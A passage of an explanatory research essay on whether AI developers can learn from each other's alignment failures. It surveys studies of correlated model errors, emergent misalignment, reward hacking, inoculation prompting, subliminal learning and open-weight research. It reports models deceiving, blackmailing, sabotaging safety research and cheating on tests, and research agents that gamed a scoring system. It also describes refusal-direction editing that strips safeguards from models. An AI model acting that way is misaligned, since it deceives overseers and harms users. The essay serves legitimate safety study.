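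Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others. A single underlying factor accounted for 60.2% of the variation, nearly eight times as much as the next one. Self-preservation was the exception, since scores on it were almost uncorrelated with the rest.

This factor is different from ρ, because two models with equally poor overall scores may still fail in different conversations. But it suggests that models differ mainly in how much they misbehave, rather than in the kind of misbehaviour. If so, a developer whose models score well has probably already met most of the failures that a developer with poor scores still has, and would learn little from that developer, which could learn a great deal in return. The formula for the effective number of developers doesn't account for this difference, because it assumes that all developers are in a similar position.

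Part of the factor is ability, since its correlation of 0.72 with a general index of model capability accounts for about half of its variation. Petrova and Burden also had fewer models than behaviours, so the factor is less certain than it appears from the 60.2%. The judge's scores matched people's scores well, but the judge and the human raters seldom picked out the same faults in a bad conversation, and developers learn from the faults rather than the scores.

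The models did share one weakness, almost regardless of quality. Fourteen of the 24, including the best three, had their worst results in robustness, the ability to withstand deliberate attacks such as attempts to talk a model out of its rules.

### The same harmful training on different models

In the tests so far, each company's training differed in ways that outsiders can't see. Researchers can make a cleaner comparison by giving several models identical harmful training. They do this to study emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. In the original experiment, a version of GPT-4o trained only on insecure code began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

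For *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 such datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of the training. On their scale, 0 means the training made the model no worse and 1 means it became as bad as possible. The averages ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with Llama-3.3-70B at 0.306 and Gemma-4-31B at 0.079.

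Qwen3.8 appears to resist the problem, which other developers would want to learn from, but its result may instead reflect how it was retrained. Domingues and colleagues used a light form of retraining that leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds small trainable parts. Qwen3.8 has an unusual hybrid design, and the added parts reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers, so the bad examples may not have changed the model much. The two older Qwen models in the study scored 0.236 and 0.197, so their developer doesn't seem to have a general way to prevent the problem.

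At the other extreme, Ministral's scores on ability tests fell by almost 7 percentage points, so some of its apparent misalignment may come from reduced ability. Domingues and colleagues also trained each model only once on each dataset, so repeating the training might change some of the figures.

The models differed less in the kinds of damage than in the amounts. Deception increased in every model, though only barely in Qwen3.8, and was the largest change for nine of the 13 datasets. Help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons increased the least. Most researchers measure emergent misalignment with a single rate from eight standard questions, but training runs with the same rate could still behave quite differently. Among pairs of runs with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one of the eight behaviours. Researchers who compare only the single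 rate will therefore overestimate how similarly models fail.

Even models that behave identically may do so for different reasons, and a learning cycle is supposed to find those reasons. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) made three misaligned versions of one small Qwen model, using harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. They then looked for the attention heads responsible, which are small components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Out of 368 candidates, the same three heads appeared in the top five for all three versions, which would almost never happen by chance.

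To check that the heads mattered, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of the top five heads in each version with those of the same heads in the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 39% to 23% for the medical version, from 51% to 13% for the financial one, and from 42% to 11% for the sports one. Replacing random heads had much less effect. The remaining misbehaviour must come from elsewhere in the model. The test used only nine questions.

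So different bad data can harm a model through the same parts. But all three versions started as the same model, in which each attention head already had its role. Head 4 in layer 21 of one company's model has no special connection to head 4 in layer 21 of another company's separately trained model. The experiment is good evidence that the many derivatives of one open-weight model are near copies when counting cycles of trial and error, but it can't show whether a Claude model and a GPT model that both blackmail an engineer do so for the same internal reason.

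### Mistakes on ordinary questions

The best quantitative evidence comes from questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards that record each model's answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

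Models from the same company agreed on their mistakes 2 to 7 percentage points more than other models did. But more accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Both studies rely on multiple-choice questions, which are weak evidence of how models behave over a long task.

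Several later studies report ρ itself:

- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another.
- Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better, as models often do when they act as graders in training.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates by 15 small models.
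- *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used five models to label software.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts of 568 events by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

The last column of the table applies the formula for the effective number of developers to the models in each row.

| Task | Models | ρ | Effective number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
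| Judging answers | 5 open-weight models, each with 2 prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 of 10 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Sentence logic | 9 from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 of 9 | Kohli |
| Labelling software | 5 | 0.52 | 1.6 of 5 | *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages* |
| Judging answers | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Numerical estimates | 15 small models | 0.59 | 1.6 of 15 | *Shared Item-Level Error* |
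| Judging answers for safety | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.60 | 1.4 of 3 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Forecasting | GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 of 3 | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* |

The forecasting figure is probably too high for this question, because when something surprising happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, however independently they think. But correlations between human forecasters are lower, typically 0.1 to 0.3, so surprise can't explain all of the correlation between models.

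The high figure for the frontier judges has a similar problem, because some of the reference answers may be wrong. Suppose that 4% of them are, and that each judge makes real mistakes on about another 4% of the questions, independently of the other judges. Each judge will then appear to be wrong 8% of the time, which is about what Hossain and colleagues observed, and the correlation between judges will be about 0.43. The same faulty answers would produce a correlation of only about 0.1 between one of these judges and a weak one that is right two thirds of the time. Hossain and colleagues found 0.07 between frontier and open-weight judges.

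They did test the effect of bad reference answers by flipping up to 10% of them at random, and the correlation barely changed. But they report this for the open-weight judges, which make so many mistakes that a few bad answers make little difference. Faulty answer keys might also explain part of the trend that Goel and colleagues found, since they cause a growing share of the apparent mistakes as models improve. Kohli's figure of 0.39 is less vulnerable to this problem, because the correct answer to each question was the one chosen by a majority of 100 people.

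Models from different companies are about as likely to fail in the same ways as models from the same company. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. *Shared Item-Level Error* reports no clear difference between models of the same family and others. But using a different model does reduce the correlation, which was 0.91 between two attempts by the same small model and 0.59 between attempts by different models.

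An average across models can also hide groups that fail in similar ways. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks and found eight with almost identical patterns of error, with an average correlation of 0.90. Claude and Gemini had patterns different from those eight and from each other, with a correlation of just 0.12. The developer of one of the eight would learn much more from Claude or Gemini than from the other seven.

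### Failures that every model shares

A failure shared by every model is the worst case for learning from rivals, because comparing the models won't reveal it. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that the pairwise correlation ρ can't show how common such failures are. Suppose three models each fail on half of all questions, and each pair fails together on a quarter of them. Then ρ is zero for every pair, whether all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions or on none.

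Chen found that all 67 models from 21 providers failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1%. The true excess may be smaller, because 17 is a small number and a problem with a faulty answer key would count as a failure for all 67 models. Kohli also found more shared failures than expected. All nine of his models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

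Agreement among many models doesn't prove that they are all safe. If every company's model passes a test, they may all have learned to fake what the test measures, or they may all misunderstand it.

### Why models become alike

The most obvious cause of shared failures is shared training data. Every developer trains on huge amounts of public text, and much of it must be the same. Developers also use similar training methods, such as rewarding answers that people or other models prefer. Outsiders can't see the details of the data or methods, so they have to infer the causes from the finished models.

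Research into why models make similar mistakes is so far inconclusive. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models post-trained to follow instructions, which suggests that post-training contributes. They also found that an unusual architecture may not be enough to make a model's mistakes different. Hossain and colleagues tried to produce the effect directly by training three open-weight models with a common reinforcement-learning method. The correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The models were small and the training was brief and light, so the much heavier training at frontier companies could still make models more alike, but the result is evidence against the idea that the method alone does so.

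Hard questions, which all models tend to get wrong, are another possible cause of shared failures, but they seem to explain only a little. Question difficulty accounted for about 7% of the gap between Kohli's panel and nine independent judges, and adjusting for it left the correlation among Hossain and colleagues' frontier judges almost unchanged on their main dataset.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, could create much closer ties. It is a cheap way to pass on abilities, but it can also pass on flaws. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers had Claude and Gemini carry out the same harmless tasks, then trained another model on records of the work. The model leaked information in 4.6% of tests before this training, compared with 11.0% after training on Claude's records and 15.5% after training on Gemini's. Rates of blackmail stayed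 close to zero in both cases.

The tasks and instructions were the same, so the difference must have come from how each model did the work. A developer that buys or copies training data from a competitor's model may therefore acquire a problem that no filter for harmful content would catch. The experiment doesn't show that the trained model came to resemble its teacher in general, or how much frontier developers use each other's outputs.

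Some models are probably connected in ways that outsiders can't see. Kim and colleagues noticed that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two. Counting the two developers as independent would have been badly misleading.

### What value of ρ to use

Nobody can yet give a value of ρ for alignment failures. The measurements above concern right and wrong answers. Most studies of misbehaviour report how often each model misbehaves, but two models with the same rate may misbehave in completely different situations. The per-scenario results in *AM-Bench* would allow a first estimate, because one could check whether each pair of models misbehaves in the same scenarios.

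Even that would measure only how similar the failures are, while the formula requires knowing how similar the lessons are. Two companies may see the same sabotage but trace it to different graders, in which case each can learn something from the other. Or they may see different behaviour with the same cause, such as training that rewards hiding mistakes.

Most measured correlations for ordinary mistakes fall between 0.2 and 0.6, and that range can stand in for the correlation between alignment failures. Five developers would then count as 2.8 independent ones at a correlation of 0.2, or 1.5 at 0.6. In the earlier two-year example, with a transfer rate of 1/3 and no delay, each developer would have the equivalent of 4.8 lessons at 0.2 and 3.5 at 0.6, compared with 3 if it had learned alone. The high end of the range seems more plausible for failures caused by something every company does,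 like rewarding answers that look good to people, and the low end for failures caused by one company's particular data or graders.

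## Whether fixes and research tools carry over from one model to another

If Claude and Gemini both blackmail an engineer, the training that stopped Claude from doing this may have no effect on Gemini. Experiments suggest that how often one company's fix works on another's model varies a lot with what the companies share. A general training recipe can work on quite different models, but a tool made for one model may be useless on another.

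### What can get in the way

The company that repaired its spreadsheet assistant could share its diagnosis and its new training examples with a competitor. The diagnosis will be useful if the competitor has a similar grader, but the examples may not help, because their effect depends on the model being trained.

One reason is that base models, which are what pretraining produces before any post-training, differ from each other. Post-training often strengthens or weakens habits that the base model already has, so the same examples can affect two models differently. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes a case in *Investigating reward hacking*. It trained several open-weight models to reward hack, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by tampering with the tests that a program is supposed to pass. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models then cheated more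 in new ways whether or not anyone asked them to, but Qwen models did so only when asked. A developer who had studied only Qwen might think that keeping such requests away from the model is enough to prevent this.

Model size also affects what carries over. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, points out that a model too weak to find a grader's flaw can't exploit it, so a grader that seems safe with a small model may fail with a larger one. The rest of the training recipe can also undo a fix, for instance if a competitor follows it with a lot more reinforcement learning. A method may depend on a quirk of the data researchers used to develop it. Some tools, such as a lie detector built from a model's internal activity, refer to specific parts of one model, so researchers have to rebuild them for the next.

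### Methods that agents found on small Qwen models

An April 2026 experiment shows how far a method can carry over before it fails. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on the open problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. Researchers study this because people may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

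The agents tried to raise a score called the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

*PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible student's score − teacher's score)*

The best possible student is the same strong model trained on correct answers. Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the best possible student is right 80% of the time. If the strong model reaches 75% after learning from the weak teacher, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points between them, so the PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it matches the best possible student.

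The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to judge which of two chat answers is better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 after five days and 800 agent-hours, costing about $18,000.

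That figure probably slightly overstates how well the methods worked. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could keep whichever attempt scored best. Some also cheated, for example by changing one answer at a time and watching the score to learn which answers were right. The researchers disqualified the cheating they found, but the methods' results elsewhere are better evidence.

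The methods carried over fairly well to new tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical solutions and 0.47 on judging code, which was still double the human baseline. A second method scored 0.75 on maths but made performance on code worse. It relied on the strong model's own untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code than for maths.

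One method failed to carry over to a production model. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's real training system, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the Qwen models, so the test gives no direct evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

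The method that failed first prompts the untrained strong model to choose between answers, using several wordings and both orders. It then uses those choices to estimate where the weak teacher is likely to be wrong, and corrects those labels before training. On Anthropic's production data, the untrained model's preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that their prompt was poor, because it only let the model reply with a single letter. But the second method had failed on code for much the same reason, because the strong model's own judgments weren't useful there. Wen and colleagues conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets, and carry over only where those features are present again.

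The experiment also tested how much parallel researchers duplicate each other's work. Each agent on the first team had a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. A second team of nine had no starting points and soon settled on a few similar ideas, such as having the model learn from its own answers. Its PGR was almost triple the human baseline but well short of the first team's 0.97. This fits well with Trammell's warning about copies of one model sharing the same biases, though with only one team of each kind, some of the difference may be luck.

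### Ten failures, and larger models

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August paper by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reported much more success in carrying methods over. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on ten alignment failures, one at a time, using small models from five families: Qwen, Microsoft's Phi, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, and Olmo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Each method got about half an hour of training on one graphics processor. Its score was the share of the gap between the model's behaviour before this training and perfect behaviour that it closed, averaged over several tests. If a method brought no improvement on even one test, its total score was zero. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

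For each failure, they then picked one of the leading methods and used it to train a larger model. In four of the ten cases, the larger model came from a different family:

| Failure | Developed on | Then tried on | Size ratio | Best share of gap closed on the small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power seeking | Llama 3B | Phi 14B | 4.7 | 41% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo 7B | Phi 14B | 2 | 39% |
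| Social bias | Olmo 7B | Phi 14B | 2 | 60% |
| Jailbreaks | Phi 3.8B | Olmo 7B | 1.8 | 67% |
| Deception | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | 4.5 | 82% |
| Privacy violation | Phi 3.8B | Phi 14B | 3.7 | 57% |
| Hallucination | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | 2.7 | 40% |
| Prompt injection | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2 | 79% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2 | 26% |
| Reward hacking | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2 | 96% |

All ten larger models improved on a test that the agents had never seen. The four cases in different families are the most encouraging because they come closest to one developer using another's fix.

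The researchers carried over the training method rather than a finished dataset. About three quarters of the methods the agents proposed built their training examples partly from the model's own answers, so each new model supplied some of its own training data. This probably helps a method work on other models. But the largest model in the table has 14 billion parameters and is far from the frontier.

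### Why the second study went better

The agents in August had to improve scores on several tests at once, which seems to have mattered a great deal. To check this, Chen and colleagues had one team work on a single test for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a text it is processing. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same failure, it closed the gap by 2% on one and widened it by 12% on the other. Fixes from three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak test also transferred poorly. So a fix can fail to transfer even to another test of the same failure on the same model, and a company that receives a fix developed against one test shouldn't expect it to help much.

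The problems were also more familiar. The agents mostly refined published ways to reduce sycophancy or jailbreaks, and 98% of the sycophancy proposals used the same published technique. Varied starting points had helped in April, but this time jailbreak teams that began with five different human ideas did no better than teams that began with none, over seven runs of each kind. The extra variety had disappeared after about 20 methods. Perhaps the best approach to a well-studied problem is easy enough to find that agents don't need different starting points.

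Chen and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a frontier model somewhat stronger than Sonnet 5, before it had gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only supply training data, not change the training method. It tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best used only about 2,400 examples. According to Anthropic, that solution closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

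This is impressive, but it doesn't overturn the failure on Sonnet 4. The agent in August developed its fix on the production model itself, so it didn't have to carry a method over from small models, as the researchers did in April. The comparison with the released model also favours the agent, because it was optimising for the same kind of automated audit that produced the final scores. Nobody has tested whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

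The procedure for finding fixes did carry over. Week-long searches on two larger open models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, also made both models safer on all ten dimensions they targeted. If a developer can search for a fix on its own model in a few days, it has less need of a rival's fix, but it still needs good tests to search against. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having ideas to designing evaluations. In that case, the most valuable thing a rival could share may be a varied set of tests, or news of a failure that nobody has a test for yet.

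Neither study measures the transfer rate. The August tests compare a borrowed method with no fix, so a method could lose much of its value when transferred and still pass. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to compare the borrowed method with the best one that agents could find by working on the larger model from the start. That would be fairly quick for small models, since a search takes two days at most.

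### A training effect that depended on the model

Results from one family of models can mislead even when the experiment is sound. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics. Rewarding correct answers raised the model's accuracy on a standard test by 29.1 percentage points, but giving rewards at random still raised it by 21.4 points. Llama and Olmo models gained little from random rewards, or got worse.

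Anyone who tested a new grader only on this Qwen model could therefore see a big improvement and credit the grader, even though assigning grades at random would have worked almost as well. Alignment researchers face the same risk if they test a new reward, such as one for honesty, on a single model family.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the improvement from random rewards to a bias in the training algorithm. The effects of random rewards should cancel out on average, but the algorithm limits the size of each update in a way that favours whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often writes its solutions in the style of a Python program, and it is more accurate when it does. Training with random rewards made it do this more often, and its accuracy rose too.

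Other researchers disagree about the cause, and *Checking the Checkers* covers two competing explanations. One is that the model had seen the test before. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model completed 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, and the gains largely vanished on a 2025 competition. The other is that the bias is too small to matter and sufficiently strong models of any family can improve this way. The dispute remains open because the experiments used different prompts, settings and models.

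Model family may be the wrong guide to whether a method carries over, because results can differ between versions of the same model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports an experiment that gave correct or random rewards to versions of Olmo 2 saved at different points in its training. The earliest versions hardly improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards, and among the latest, some runs also reached high accuracy with random ones. The same training can therefore have little effect at one stage and a large effect at a later one, so two companies with similar models might get different results from a shared method if they apply it at different stages.

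### Traits that pass between related models

*Subliminal Learning*, by Cloud and colleagues (2025), describes the clearest case of something passing between related models but not between unrelated ones. The researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it write sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard anything that isn't a number and train a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student says "cat" more often than before, although its training data contains nothing about cats.

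Cloud and colleagues found this effect only when the teacher and student had the same base model, or very closely matched ones. Their explanation is that in related models the same parameters are involved in both numbers and cats. Training the student to write numbers a little more like the teacher's therefore also makes it a little more like the teacher in other ways. In an unrelated model, the parameters don't correspond in this way, so training on the numbers doesn't have this effect.

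Even when models share a base, the effect doesn't always appear. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1. It also depended on the prompt. One Qwen student named wolves 50% of the time when given the same standard opening instructions as in training, but only 13% of the time without them, compared with about 9% before training. The effect appeared only with LoRA, which trains small parts added to the model, and not when Nief and colleagues retrained the whole model. It was strongest when the added parts were of medium size.

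So this doesn't look like an important way for companies that train their own base models to pick up a rival's flaws, though records of a model's actual work, like those from Claude and Gemini, can still pass flaws on. People who build on the same open-weight model and train on each other's outputs are the most exposed.

The LoRA result matters more widely because many of the experiments on emergent misalignment and its remedies use LoRA. Researchers outside the big companies often use it because it is cheap. A frontier developer that retrains all of a model's parameters can't assume that either the problems or the fixes from those experiments will look the same.

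### Tools that look inside a model

Interpretability tools are the most obviously difficult to move between models, but the procedure for building one may carry over even when the tool doesn't. In refusal-direction editing, for example, researchers record a model's internal activity when it refuses requests and when it complies, and treat the difference as the direction that represents refusal. Strengthening the activity in that direction makes the model refuse more. The direction is a list of numbers that has no meaning in another model, but researchers can repeat the steps to find that model's own direction.

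In the August study, the agents used Phi-4-mini to develop methods against jailbreaks that combined this kind of editing with ordinary safety training. The selected method still worked on Olmo 7B, which has a different developer and different training data. However, this result comes from only one pair of small models, and it is for the combined method, so the editing may have contributed little.

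Researchers can also carry a test problem, rather than a tool, over to another model. Anthropic once trained a model to exploit its graders' biases while concealing this, then had four teams try to uncover the hidden goal. Outsiders couldn't test their own methods on that model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt it and released the replica with its training data (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). Anyone can now check whether an auditing tool finds this goal, though a tool that succeeds may still need a lot of work before it suits a different model.

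### Anthropic's reward-hacking result on other models

The best test of whether a published lesson carries over to other models began in November 2025, when Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a failure and a remedy for it. They had taught a model about some ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. The model learned to cheat and also became broadly misaligned. For example, it sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

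The remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to cheat, but it doesn't become misaligned in other ways, presumably because cheating with permission doesn't teach it that it is the kind of model that breaks rules.

In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters. They had to build substitutes because they didn't have Claude's weights or the details of Anthropic's post-training and coding tasks.

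The cheating reproduced well, at least when the prompt described the possible cheats. The broader misalignment reproduced much less consistently. One small Olmo model framed an innocent colleague in 65% of trials on one test, but misbehaved in only a few per cent of trials on most of the others. The most misaligned models in the main experiments misbehaved between 4% and 13% of the time, averaged over the tests. Golechha and colleagues suggest that weaker models may not associate cheating with being bad as strongly as Claude does, or may have less sense of themselves as a particular character. Either way, a model could learn to cheat without drawing wider conclusions about itself.

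Even the tests didn't carry over intact. Anthropic's grading worked well for Claude, but it counted open models as misaligned when they merely said they had no goals or wrote gibberish. Another test required the model to decode a simple cipher. Most of the open models couldn't, so they appeared perfectly safe. Golechha and colleagues dropped the question about goals and the cipher test, and replaced the graders for the rest. Companies that exchange tests will need to do similar checks, or they may mistake a difference in ability for a difference in alignment.

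Inoculation prompts showed no clear benefit when Golechha and colleagues trained the smaller Olmo model six times, each time with different instructions about cheating. The highest rates of misalignment on two of the tests came from runs with inoculation prompts. But this is weak evidence against the prompts, because the researchers did only one run for each instruction and used a training setting that they later found tends to produce less misalignment, which left little for the prompts to reduce.

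A second attempt succeeded in September. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that the model could pass only by cheating, and did five runs of each kind. The models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, but with inoculation prompts they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat.

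So the remedy carries over to at least one model from another developer. The two groups used different models, tasks, training settings and scoring, so it is unclear why their results differed. Jose and Stastny tried only one model, so the remedy might still fail on others. Rivals could have tried it as soon as Anthropic published it, but a company that waited for this outside confirmation would have lost ten months. In the two-year example, a delay that long wastes most of the rivals' lessons.

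Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the same message in a way that would survive later training by someone else. A prompt works only if the developer controls the training in which the cheating occurs, so lasting protection would be especially useful for models that anyone can download and retrain. They trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws, then ran the same reinforcement learning without the special prompt.

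The documents worked by most checks. The model described reward hacking favourably, defended this view in debates, and approved of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. Jose and Stastny think the documents may have strengthened the link between cheating and misbehaviour that they were meant to break. A developer that checked only what the model said would have reported a successful fix, and any rival that copied the fix would have made its own model worse.

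## What open-weight models let outside researchers learn

Jose and Stastny could retrain Llama-3.3-70B on thousands of artificial documents because Meta lets anyone download the model. A paid service would have given them much less control. Outsiders who have the weights can run most of a learning cycle themselves. They can produce a failure, look for its cause inside the model, change the training, and see whether the failure goes away. How much this helps a frontier developer depends on how closely the downloaded model resembles the developer's own.

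### What researchers can do with the weights

Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it further on their own examples, but customers can use only the training methods the company offers. Someone who has the weights can use any method, including reinforcement learning with a deliberately bad grader. This freedom makes it practical to build model organisms outside the big companies.

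Researchers can sometimes discover a failure through a developer's service, without having the model's weights. The original experiment on emergent misalignment relied on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. But a service that returns only text doesn't show which parts of the model caused the failure. Haseeb and Tahir needed the weights of a Qwen model to trace misbehaviour to particular attention heads.

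Researchers who have a model's weights can record its internal activity, the numbers that each layer computes as the model processes a text. They can also change this activity, which is more useful for finding causes. For example, a pattern that appears whenever a model lies may cause the lie or merely accompany it. If researchers suppress the pattern and the model stops lying, they have much better evidence that the pattern is a cause.

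Outside researchers can also read an open-weight reasoning model's whole chain of thought. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, showed users only a summary of its chain of thought, while DeepSeek-R1, released with open weights a few months later, shows all of it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives R1 as an example of a release that made independent safety research on a nearly frontier model possible.

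A downloaded model doesn't change, so a second team can start from exactly the same parameters years later and change one thing. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) points out that when a company withdraws an old version of a closed model, outsiders can no longer repeat experiments on it. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. That was good for users, but outsiders could no longer study the faulty version.

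### One study from download to result

Refusal-direction editing, which AI agents later used against jailbreaks, comes from a 2024 study by Andy Arditi and colleagues. They wanted to know what happens inside a chat model when it refuses a harmful request, so they downloaded 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

To find the refusal direction in each model, the researchers compared the model's average activity just before it began to answer 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones. This produced several candidate directions from different layers, and they kept the one that worked best on a separate set of requests.

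So far they had only a correlation, and the direction might have represented the requests' unpleasant subject matter rather than the decision to refuse. To test this, they removed the direction from the model's activity while it answered 100 new harmful requests, and the refusals largely disappeared. When they added the direction, the models refused harmless requests, such as one for the health benefits of yoga.

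They then edited the weights so that no part of the model could produce activity in that direction. This made the change permanent and left most general abilities almost intact. Anyone can make the same edit to remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and the developer can't recall the copies.

Arditi and colleagues could have sent the requests and counted the refusals through a paid service, but they could have done little else. With the weights, they learned that refusal in 13 models from several developers depended largely on a single direction that is easy to remove. This is useful to any developer that trains models to refuse, and they didn't need a frontier model to discover it. But the study doesn't show which part of each model's training made refusal so fragile, because the weights are only the end product of training.

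### When the weights aren't enough

Most open-weight developers don't publish their training data or training code. Miller and colleagues reserve the term "open source" for models that come with open weights and code, adequate documentation of the training data, and a licence that lets people use, study, change and share them freely. The Allen Institute for AI goes further with its Olmo models by publishing the training data itself, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points during training.

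Public training data lets researchers check whether a model was trained on a particular test. Qwen's training data is private, so researchers who suspected that Qwen2.5-Math had been trained on its mathematics test had to infer this from how well it completed the text of the questions. With Olmo, whose training data is public, they could have searched for the test. The same check matters for alignment tests, because a model that behaves well in a published blackmail scenario may have been trained on descriptions of that scenario.

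Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, let researchers see when a behaviour appeared. The experiment that gave random rewards to Olmo 2 depended on them. Someone with only the finished model can't check whether an unwanted behaviour started in pretraining or post-training. Some open-weight developers also publish the base model, which lets researchers at least distinguish those two stages.

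With both the data and the code, researchers can study how different training would have changed a model, such as whether removing dangerous material before pretraining would have made it safer. Casper and colleagues report mixed evidence on this kind of filtering. In several experiments, it greatly reduced what models knew about biological weapons and related topics, but one version had little effect on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. Developers often don't say how much data they filtered or how much computing power they used to do it, so outsiders can't tell whether filtering itself failed or only that version of it.

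To find out, someone would have to train two models from scratch that differ only in the filter, which requires the data, the code and a lot of computing power. The answer probably depends on what the filter is meant to prevent. Casper and colleagues think current evidence favours filtering out whole fields of science or engineering, and that filtering works less durably against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. That is discouraging for alignment, which concerns what a model tends to do more than what it knows.

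Fully open models tend to be much smaller than the leading open-weight ones. A researcher may therefore have to choose between a model whose whole training history is public and one capable enough to show the failure they want to study.

### How researchers use open and closed models

Miller and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, studied how researchers use open models' weights. They reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned any of eight open model families, and counted 258 cases in which the research needed the weights. They also reviewed about 200 papers that mentioned closed models, and found that 137 of them used one.

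They found eight kinds of use:

- Five need the weights. Researchers continue a model's pretraining on new data, compress it, combine it with other models, modify it in other ways, or measure how it runs on different hardware.
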